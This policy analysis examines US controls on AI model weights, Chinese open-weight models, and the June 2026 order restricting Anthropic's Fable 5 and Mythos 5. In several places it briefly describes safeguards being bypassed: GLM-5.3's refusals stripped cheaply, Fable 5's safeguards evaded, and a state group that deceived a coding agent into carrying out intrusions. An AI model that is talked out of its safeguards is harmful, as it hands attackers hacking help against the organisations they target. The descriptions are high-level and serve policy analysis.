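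Freedom of speech would also apply before publication, at least in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether that protection covers weights. Researchers study them to learn how models work, but people mostly use them to run software.

The government could also argue that it wants to control what weights do. It has long taken this approach to encryption software, which the export regulations cover for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". A ban on publishing weights would face a serious legal challenge, but the ban might survive. A duty to test a model before publishing it would restrict speech less and should be easier to defend.

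BIS also cited the benefits of open weights, which let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks. Small companies have used them to build many of the best translation apps. Closed weights are available only to the developer, its partners and anyone who steals them. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

Finally, by the marginal-risk argument, controlling a model achieves little if rivals can already download one as good. The argument supports exempting a new open model only if it is no better than existing ones. The Diffusion Rule also exempted a model that became the best open model in the world, even though nobody could download anything as capable before. DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 followed the argument more closely by setting stricter conditions for a model that matched or beat the best open one.

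### The least reversible release gets the lightest treatment

Publishing weights is the one kind of release that a developer cannot undo, yet the Diffusion Rule did not require a licence for it. An American company that wanted to give a controlled model's weights to one bank in Warsaw would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. The company could have put the same weights on a public website without a licence, and anyone, including the bank, could have downloaded them.

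BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights apply at least as much to weights on a public website, which makes the exemption for open weights harder to defend. BIS warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, that one leak would be hard to contain, and that safeguards are easier to remove for anyone who has the weights.

The exemption therefore depended on open models being less dangerous. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. That was a reasonable basis for an exemption at the time.

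In 2024 the NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on open models, compare it with specified thresholds and decide when the risks justified a new approach. BIS cited the NTIA's work and promised to keep monitoring, but its rule set no level at which the exemption for open models would end. If open models became stronger, the only automatic effect would be to exempt more closed models too.

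By the summer of 2026, the best open models were still behind the best closed ones in hacking, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, for example, could build complete exploits without human help. BIS's comparison with closed models would not have caught this, but a fixed limit on a particular skill might have.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that stricter rules for American open models would not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing theirs. This reply is strong as long as the best open models are Chinese, because an American release that only matches them adds little risk. It would be much weaker if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese one.

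### Would companies publish to escape control?

CSIS predicted that the Diffusion Rule would turn open release into an "escape hatch". If a company in India or the United Arab Emirates trained a large enough model on American chips, US export controls would cover the weights unless the company published them. CSIS expected countries outside the favoured group to turn to open development, which China would lead as its biggest contributor.

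The incentive would have been weaker for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell access to their models, so publishing the weights would give away the product. The controls also restricted them less, because they could serve foreign customers through an API without a licence. A company with several closed models might have been more tempted. In the worked example, the owner of models A, B and C could have exempted all three by publishing a stronger one, though that would have meant giving away its best model.

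Nobody has observed this effect, and the Diffusion Rule could hardly have produced it, since the government dropped the rule before anyone had to comply. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule came out, but it had released R1's base model in December, before the rule existed, so the timing is no evidence that DeepSeek published R1 because of the rule. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes the irony of an open Chinese release so soon after an American attempt to control the spread of AI. The timing does show how much an exemption for open weights leaves uncontrolled.

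The other two rules create less of an incentive. A European developer could avoid some paperwork by publishing a smaller model, but would gain nothing by publishing one above 10^25 operations, where the expensive duties begin. The August framework doesn't require a licence. But a source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", so developers of closed models may feel a pressure that open developers don't.

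### Who bears the cost?

If only closed models face controls, their developers pay for compliance that their open competitors avoid. CSIS counted 19 requirements for companies that wanted the Diffusion Rule's broadest authorisation to build data centres abroad, and the strictest requirements concerned the security of weights. The cost of securing weights is not really unfair, since a company that publishes its weights no longer needs to protect them. The Carnegie Endowment judged the requirements for weights less burdensome than leaked drafts had suggested. Because BIS never enforced the requirements, their cost is unknown.

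If early government access under the June order delayed a release by the full 30 days, the delay would use up about a fifth of a five-month lead over open models. Neither the government nor the companies have published figures on actual delays.

Critics have predicted that both American policies would help Chinese developers. In April 2025, seven Republican senators, who mainly objected to the Diffusion Rule's limits on American exports, warned that it would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. In August 2026, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that leaving open models out of the new framework could give Chinese developers a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

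Chinese open models have become very popular, as Dunivin's count of scientific papers showed. But the exemptions cannot explain much of this growth, because the Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice and the framework arrived only in August. Price is a more likely cause. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for R1 as OpenAI did for o1, a comparable closed model.

The framework treats American open models just as lightly. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more of these models after July's alarm about Chinese ones. It is too early to tell whether American companies will release more, since a large model takes months to train and the framework is only four months old.

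## When restrictions target Chinese open-weight models

As long as American companies release few strong open models, rules about open weights and rules about Chinese models will mostly affect the same Chinese open-weight models. Two House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

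This overlap makes it easy to use evidence about one attribute in an argument about the other. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) shows that the committees' investigation covered open-weight and "API-accessible" Chinese models together from the start. However, only the API sends users' text to the developer.

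A rule aimed at "Chinese open-weight models" needs a reason that depends on both origin and openness. The worry that user data will go to China is about origin, and closing the weights could make it worse. If Alibaba kept Qwen closed and ran it only in Hangzhou, Airbnb's guests would be worse off, because their messages would go to China. The worry that hackers will strip a model's safeguards is about openness, since they could have done this to GLM-5.3 just as cheaply if an American company had published it.

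### Options that officials considered

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese models, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. Officials raised two more in 2026.

| Option | What it would do | Would it stop Americans downloading public weights? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Require a licence for exports to more Chinese labs | No | Dropped in 2025, discussed again in July 2026 |
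| Security advisory | Warn companies about threats from Chinese labs | No | Dropped in 2025 |
| Liability for US hosts | Allow hosting only by companies that guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Not directly | Dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese models as risky foreign technology | Possibly | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
| Sanctions | Punish labs found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation | Possibly | Threatened in July 2026, not imposed |
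| Public disclosure | Make companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites | No | Under discussion in November 2026 |

Host liability would make a company that American courts can reach responsible for a model's security. But nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor, so a host that had to guarantee security would be risking its business on something it couldn't check. A large cloud company might accept that risk or insure against it, but many small ones would stop offering the models, and the rule would work much like a ban.

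Of the options, the supply-chain rules best suit incoming technology. The Commerce Department used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rules rest on a 1977 emergency law that exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked orders against TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would count as informational materials. The exemption could also limit sanctions.

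Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four 2025 ideas, according to Axios. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 revived the discussion.

The disclosure plan came from the Treasury and the White House science office. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, it was unclear in mid-November whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". A bare notice on a website would not distinguish Airbnb from a company whose main product depended on Qwen, so a useful disclosure rule would have to require companies to state what each model does.

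None of these options had become a general restriction on American businesses by that point. The government had a purchasing ban for the Pentagon, an older Entity List entry for one Chinese lab, and the September advisory on distillation. It still had not punished any of the six companies it had accused. One US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

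### What an Entity List addition does to a download

Adding a company to the Entity List has almost no direct effect on model weights that are already public. The listing restricts what people can send to the company, not what they can download from it, and the export rules also exclude most published technology.

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is the hard case. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped modernise China's military. The table shows how the listing affects some ordinary transactions.

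| Transaction | Does Zhipu's listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Zhipu | Yes |
| An American engineer emails Zhipu unpublished chip designs | Yes |
| An American company downloads GLM-5.3's public weights | No |
| An American company runs GLM-5.3 for American customers | No |
| An American company sends prompts to Zhipu's own service | Only if the prompts contain unpublished technology that the rules cover |

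Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 about 17 months after the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, and GLM-5.3 about two months later. CAISI, which is part of the same department, downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Nvidia published a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in to its own systems. Nvidia needs a licence to sell Zhipu a chip because of the listing, but the listing does not stop Nvidia from adapting Zhipu's model and releasing it to the public.

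Listing a lab could still discourage Americans from using its models. A bank's lawyers may prefer to avoid anything connected with a listed company, and a host that needs technical help from the lab would have to check every file it sent to the lab. Axios's source may have meant this when saying that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Zhipu's case suggests that the deterrent is weak, at least for technology companies.

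The listing may well have slowed Zhipu's research by making chips harder to get. That would be a reason to list a lab whose progress helps a rival army, but it gives little reason to expect fewer copies of the lab's models in American products.

### The House investigation

The most detailed case for restrictions is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Over seven months, investigators collected documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They also received classified briefings and met privately with agencies, companies and academics.

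All three companies cooperated, and their answers show in unusual detail how businesses use these models. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another customised Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. IANS reports that the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

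The committees reached five findings:

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but the use is hard to track because a download requires no contract or payment.
2. Companies choose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open model offers the same combination.
3. Much of China's progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. American firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs.
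4. The Chinese government uses open weights, state money and low prices to make other countries dependent.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence for the first two findings is good, although downloads are a rough measure of use because an engineer may try a model briefly and then delete it. The committees also describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. The third finding combines two kinds of help, distillation and data sales. Distillation may involve fraud, but the data sales are ordinary business between willing companies. These sales send data out of the United States, and Washington could control them more easily than incoming downloads.

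The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Although the committees are alarmed about Chinese models in general, they mostly propose bans where a failure would be especially serious. A company like Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer service.

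### Security of the companies that use the models

The first argument for restriction is that Chinese models endanger the companies that run them. It needs three premises: the models might harm their users, companies cannot or will not deal with the danger themselves, and keeping the models out would do less harm than it prevents.

The evidence of hidden behaviour supports the first premise for sensitive uses, but much less so for ordinary business. Local hosting also removes most of the data exposure. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, replies that other risks remain. He is right about anything the developer trained into the weights, because local hosting does not remove it.

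The committees also cite Chinese military purchasing. A July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project asked for four Chinese companies' models, which would run on a network cut off from the internet. Some American companies run models from the same families. The purchases show that the Chinese army finds the models useful, but not that anyone altered them to harm Airbnb. If anything, an army that runs published weights on its own closed network is taking the same precaution as an American company that hosts them locally.

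In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defends the second premise. He expects companies and utilities to choose the cheaper product regardless of security. That concern is serious when other people would bear the harm, as when a utility's mistake cuts off a town's electricity. It is less convincing for a company that would bear most of the damage itself, and Anysphere has already told the committees that it would explore phasing the models out.

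Whether the third premise holds depends on how the model is used. A flaw in Airbnb's assistant might produce rude or mistaken replies about a refund, while a flaw in Cursor's agent could end up in the software of thousands of companies, including defence contractors. A single rule for both would either leave Cursor's customers exposed or burden Airbnb because of a danger it barely creates.

### Dependence on subsidised models

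Only the second argument clearly depends on a model being both Chinese and open-weight. Free weights let a model spread quickly, and the Chinese government may be subsidizing it. The argument holds only if state support keeps prices artificially low, the terms get worse once companies depend on the models, and switching away is then expensive.

Reasonable evidence supports the first two assumptions. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support them. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described the strategy as cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Licences like Kimi K3's already set extra terms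 for some large users, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The assumption about leaving is weaker. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that the company could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that uses 25 model families also seems accustomed to switching between them. DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence when talking to investigators, but six months is short compared with the time it takes to remove Huawei's equipment.

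A ban on Chinese models would immediately cut American companies off from new ones, which is what people fear Beijing might one day do. It might still make sense if it created a market for American replacements, but those would have to arrive quickly. House committees recognised in July that companies choose Chinese models for good commercial reasons (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

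Supporting American open models addresses dependence on Chinese ones without restricting access to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this position before Congress in September (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Representative Gabe Evans had introduced a bill on the subject in late August, and it passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*).

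According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to adopting American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data exposure, censorship and help with biological weapons, and publish a comparison of their cost and performance with those of American models. Only models that US persons develop and release would qualify for support.

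The bill therefore uses both origin and openness to decide which models to help, and restricts none. The public comparison may be its most valuable part, since much of the current debate depends on a few tests of a few models. But identifying barriers would not pay for a large training run, and the committees found that price and performance were the main obstacles. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

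### Attackers and the South Korean banks

The third argument is that criminals and hostile states can use Chinese open weights. The House committees cite an estimate that cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. A small criminal gang could afford that, and if one person shared the altered weights, nobody else would have to pay to make them.

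This would justify restricting American businesses only if the restriction also made the models harder for attackers to get. The recent attacks on South Korean banks are a good test of that, because the committees present them as an early warning.

The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, hackers had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, including KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana banks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Korean officials suspected that AI agents carried out at least some of the attacks. By mid-October, the attacks had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

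The security company CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to an unidentified hacker who probably speaks Chinese and wanted money. The hacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches networks for weaknesses without human help. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the hacker combined ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its use doesn't mean that Claude took part.

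A ban on American business use would not have affected these attacks, because neither the hacker nor the banks were American businesses. A ban on American hosting would have mattered only if the hacker had relied on an American host, and DeepSeek also sells access to its models from China. Zhipu was already on the Entity List. Such bans would also have cost the developers little income, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing.

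The case is also a poor argument about origin because the hacker used Grok, a US model, as well as Chinese ones. It is unclear how much each model contributed, so removing the Chinese models might have slowed the hacker or just led to more use of Grok.

Better defences could have made more difference. Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. They are also considering loosening the network separation rules, which keep banks' internal systems apart from the internet, so that banks can use AI for defence. Open-weight models could help because a bank can run them inside a separated network.

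Another case better supports the argument about Chinese models. In July a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek to scan and break into systems after Western AI services had refused to help, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). If the summary is right, the refusals hindered this hacker, and a more permissive Chinese model provided the help instead. But a rule about which models Americans may use in their offices would not have prevented that either.

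Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns about powerful open weights but doesn't support a ban. He doesn't think restricting legitimate American businesses would keep the models from attackers.

### Would a ban hurt America more than China?

The industry's main reply is that a ban would raise costs for American companies while their foreign competitors kept using the models. Two days before the July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies sent their own. According to the Atlantic Council, they called the loss of access "a tax on intelligence" and cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

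The survey is evidence that startups value openness. It polled founders in Y Combinator's own network, whose startups probably use more AI than most companies, and it counted all open-weight models. Some of those startups may use only Meta's or Nvidia's models, which a ban on Chinese models would not affect. The figure is therefore at most an upper limit on the share of those startups that would lose a model they use now.

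Brookings compares a ban on Chinese open-weight models to America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice for American drivers, slowed innovation at home, and did nothing to stop Chinese carmakers from taking over other markets. It also expects a ban to invite retaliation. The comparison is strongest on foreign markets, since an American ban would not stop a company in Brazil from using Qwen. It is weaker on innovation, because carmakers need factories and years of production to catch up, while an American lab can study a Chinese model's published weights and methods. A ban might make such study harder unless it exempted research.

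CrowdStrike's tests and CAISI's evaluations are evidence of a security threat, so Brookings overstates its case when it says that people who want restrictions cite little or no evidence. However, much of this evidence concerns weak safeguards and accidental flaws, and it does not support a ban that covers every business.

The Atlantic Council's JP Schnapper-Casteras, who is also a lawyer for a venture capital firm with AI investments, asks whether a ban would cover an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, an American startup's improved version, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He would rather the government punish conduct, by enforcing laws against fraudulent accounts and stolen trade secrets, and limit Chinese labs' access to advanced chips. The government could also decline to buy the models without stopping private companies from using them.

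This approach has the advantage of treating American and Chinese thieves alike, but the companies accused in the September advisory are in China, where American prosecutors can do little. Punishing extraction would also do nothing about Chinese models developed without copying. A bill in the U.S. Congress, introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga with Moolenaar's support, is aimed at foreign adversaries who extract technical features from closed American models.

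### The incentive to hide a base model

A restriction on Chinese models gives companies that use them a reason to hide it. Some already had reasons not to disclose it. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the base model. Companies would be more tempted to hide the origin of their models if they could lose federal contracts by disclosing it.

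Suppose a supplier fine-tunes Qwen and renames it Atlas. A software company builds Atlas into a scheduling tool, and a hospital buys the tool. If the government bans Chinese models in hospitals, the hospital and the software company may both break the rule without knowing it. Only the supplier knows that Atlas is based on Qwen, and it would lose both customers by telling them.

The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The supplier would give the list to the software company, which would pass it to the hospital. This works if the supplier tells the truth. If Atlas's weights were published, investigators could check the supplier's claim by comparing them with Qwen's, since ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the original in place. This would be much harder if Atlas ran only as a service. A determined supplier could also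 avoid using Qwen's weights by distilling Qwen into an American base model.

The purpose of disclosure affects how honest suppliers will be. A hospital that receives a private list can test the tool or keep it away from patient records, and a supplier whose model passes those tests loses little by being honest. The administration's public notices would instead rely on embarrassment, which gives suppliers a reason to describe their models vaguely or choose a product whose origin nobody has asked about. If a ban followed, the companies that had disclosed the most would be the easiest to punish.

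Payments would not identify these companies, because the bill for running free weights on rented American servers looks like any other computing bill. A spending threshold like DoorDash's $5,000 would also miss small, cheap models that make important decisions.

### Who loses access and who gains

Researchers would be among the first affected by a broad ban. Former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian warns in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Chinese model families already account for most open-weight use in some scientific work. Defenders would also lose something, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. A ban could exempt both groups, but a small hospital facing an emergency might not have time to prove it qualified.

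A ban would also remove competitors of the closed American developers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove these competitors. A single anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had come to it every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness".

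The security concerns could be valid despite the commercial motive, just as Nvidia's case for open models could be valid despite its interest in selling chips. But the motive is a reason to prefer narrow rules. A ban limited to weapons software or power-grid controls would bring OpenAI and Anthropic little extra business, while a general ban could push thousands of companies towards their services. Those companies would then depend more on a few American suppliers and could lose access if one raised its prices or withdrew a model.

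### Is it cheaper to act early?

The committees' strongest reply to these objections is that waiting would cost more than acting now. Congress's intelligence specialists warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and this led to the costly removal programme. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted them before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

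They also answer the objection that software is easier to replace than a radio on a tower by noting that an official can find a radio much more easily than a renamed model. This is a good point about tracing models, but it is less convincing about replacing them, since a company that knows where its models are can often change them quickly, as DoorDash said it could.

Whether early removal is cheaper depends on how likely it is that removal will be necessary at all. Let c be the cost of removing the models now, B the benefit companies would get from using them in the meantime, and C the cost of removing them later. Ignoring interest and any harm done before removal, acting now is cheaper if the probability p that removal will be necessary satisfies:

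p > (c + B) / C

Suppose removing the models would cost $1 billion now or $3 billion in five years, and using them until then would save companies $500 million. Removing them now would be cheaper only if the chance of having to remove them later were above 50%. If late removal cost $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 15%. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends on the likelihood of removal and the savings from using the models, as well as the cost of removing them late. A serious backdoor would also change the calculation, because the harm it did before anyone noticed it could exceed the cost of removal.

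The same formula gives different answers for different users. A model built into software for a weapon or a power station may be very hard to replace, and a hidden flaw in it could do enormous harm. Excluding the model early may make sense there even if the chance of a flaw is small. A restaurant chain that can switch models in an afternoon has little to gain by acting early, because C is hardly larger than c.

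Keeping a record of which models are in use would make late removal easier for everyone, because much of the difficulty is finding them. The record would also help if the dangerous model turned out to be American.

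## When dangerous capability is controlled through users' nationality

In June 2026 the US government acted against two closed-weight American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared the models' hacking ability, but their order to Anthropic restricted access according to users' citizenship.

### Nineteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws.

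On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The export rules generally count permanent residents as US persons, so a Canadian engineer could have kept using the models with a green card but not on a work visa.

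The order took effect at once. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Two days later, more than 120 security and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

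On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government had approved its few users. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

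The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### The two claimed powers

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. They are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which ordinary licence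 decisions can require. S&P Global (2026) reports that nobody outside Commerce had formally reviewed Lutnick's first letter.

The letter claimed two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

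The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give this concern a factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, including people with no apparent link to those services.

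### Is a prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto uses Claude, only the prompts and answers cross the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on BIS's website in June. The AI Diffusion Rule also did not restrict API access.

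Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about existing law.

The government's reading has a sensible argument behind it, because access to a model can be as harmful as a transfer of its weights. A spy could use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in a power company's network without having the weights. But Mayer Brown warns that on the same reasoning, any cloud company whose security tools find software flaws could need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps for the foreign engineers who maintain its systems. Congress or BIS could address this by writing a public rule on which kinds of access require a licence.

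It is also unclear what the letter controlled. Export law defines "technology" as information that people need to develop, produce or use another item, such as a missile part. According to Mayer Brown, the letter doesn't identify any item that people would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*) and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). It also told the court Fable 5 was "integral"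 to its platform, although the model had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether remote access is an export. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Although she represents Legion, she is right that nothing in the outcome prevents another such letter.

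### The danger and the people restricted

The government acted because of a cyber capability and a weakness in the safeguards around it, neither of which depends on a user's nationality. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the letter didn't require a licence to serve him. The shutdown cut off American criminals too, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality that evening. If it had been able to, British hospitals would have lost Fable 5 while American hackers kept it.

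The bypass also probably gave no one a new ability. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had demonstrated an attack on only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other companies can repeat the test on their own models, and the government has not published contrary evidence. If the result is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Officials could still reasonably worry in the first days that a technique that exposed minor flaws might lead to a worse one.

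### Four users and their passports

Controls based on users' nationality treat it as a proxy for hostile intent, or for the chance that a hostile government will obtain what the user learns. It is a poor proxy in ordinary cases.

| User | Did serving them require a licence? | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital in Leeds that checks its own software | Yes | Very low |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic in California | Yes | Low, and Anthropic can supervise the work |
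| A foreign intelligence officer with a US company's account | Yes, but the provider wouldn't know | High |
| An American criminal | No | High |

The hospital is a defender, and Britain helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic would still have needed to apply for a licence to serve the hospital, as for any other foreign customer. The best argument for requiring a licence here is that a hostile agency could steal the hospital's login details, but it could just as easily steal those of a hospital in Ohio.

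The engineer is a harder case, because staff may have access that customers lack, and someone who copied the weights could do lasting damage. A nationality rule is at least enforceable here, since an employer knows who works for it. But it would also keep engineers from fixing the safeguards that prompted the order. Many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstate its effect when they say, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, that such a rule locks out most of the labs' engineers because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born.

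The order most needed to stop hostile users with American accounts. They are hard to stop because people who lie to a model about their purpose will also lie about their nationality on a sign-up form. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

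In an invented example, a model has 200 million users, half of them foreign. Its hostile users are 500 Americans and 1,500 foreigners, 500 of whom can pass as American. A nationality check would block 1,000 hostile users and nearly 100 million harmless ones, or about 100,000 harmless users for each hostile one. It would miss the other 1,000 hostile users, who probably include the best-equipped spies. A government might accept these errors for a few days while officials work out how serious a bypass is, but the check would be very hard to defend as a lasting rule.

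Checking users' identity and conduct would work better than checking their nationality. A provider can ask an organisation who it is and why it needs the model, give it access, and watch for misuse. The exemptions of 26 June moved towards this by disregarding employees' nationality once the government trusted their organisation. But vetting takes time, and small hospitals will tend to be vetted last.

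### What allies lost

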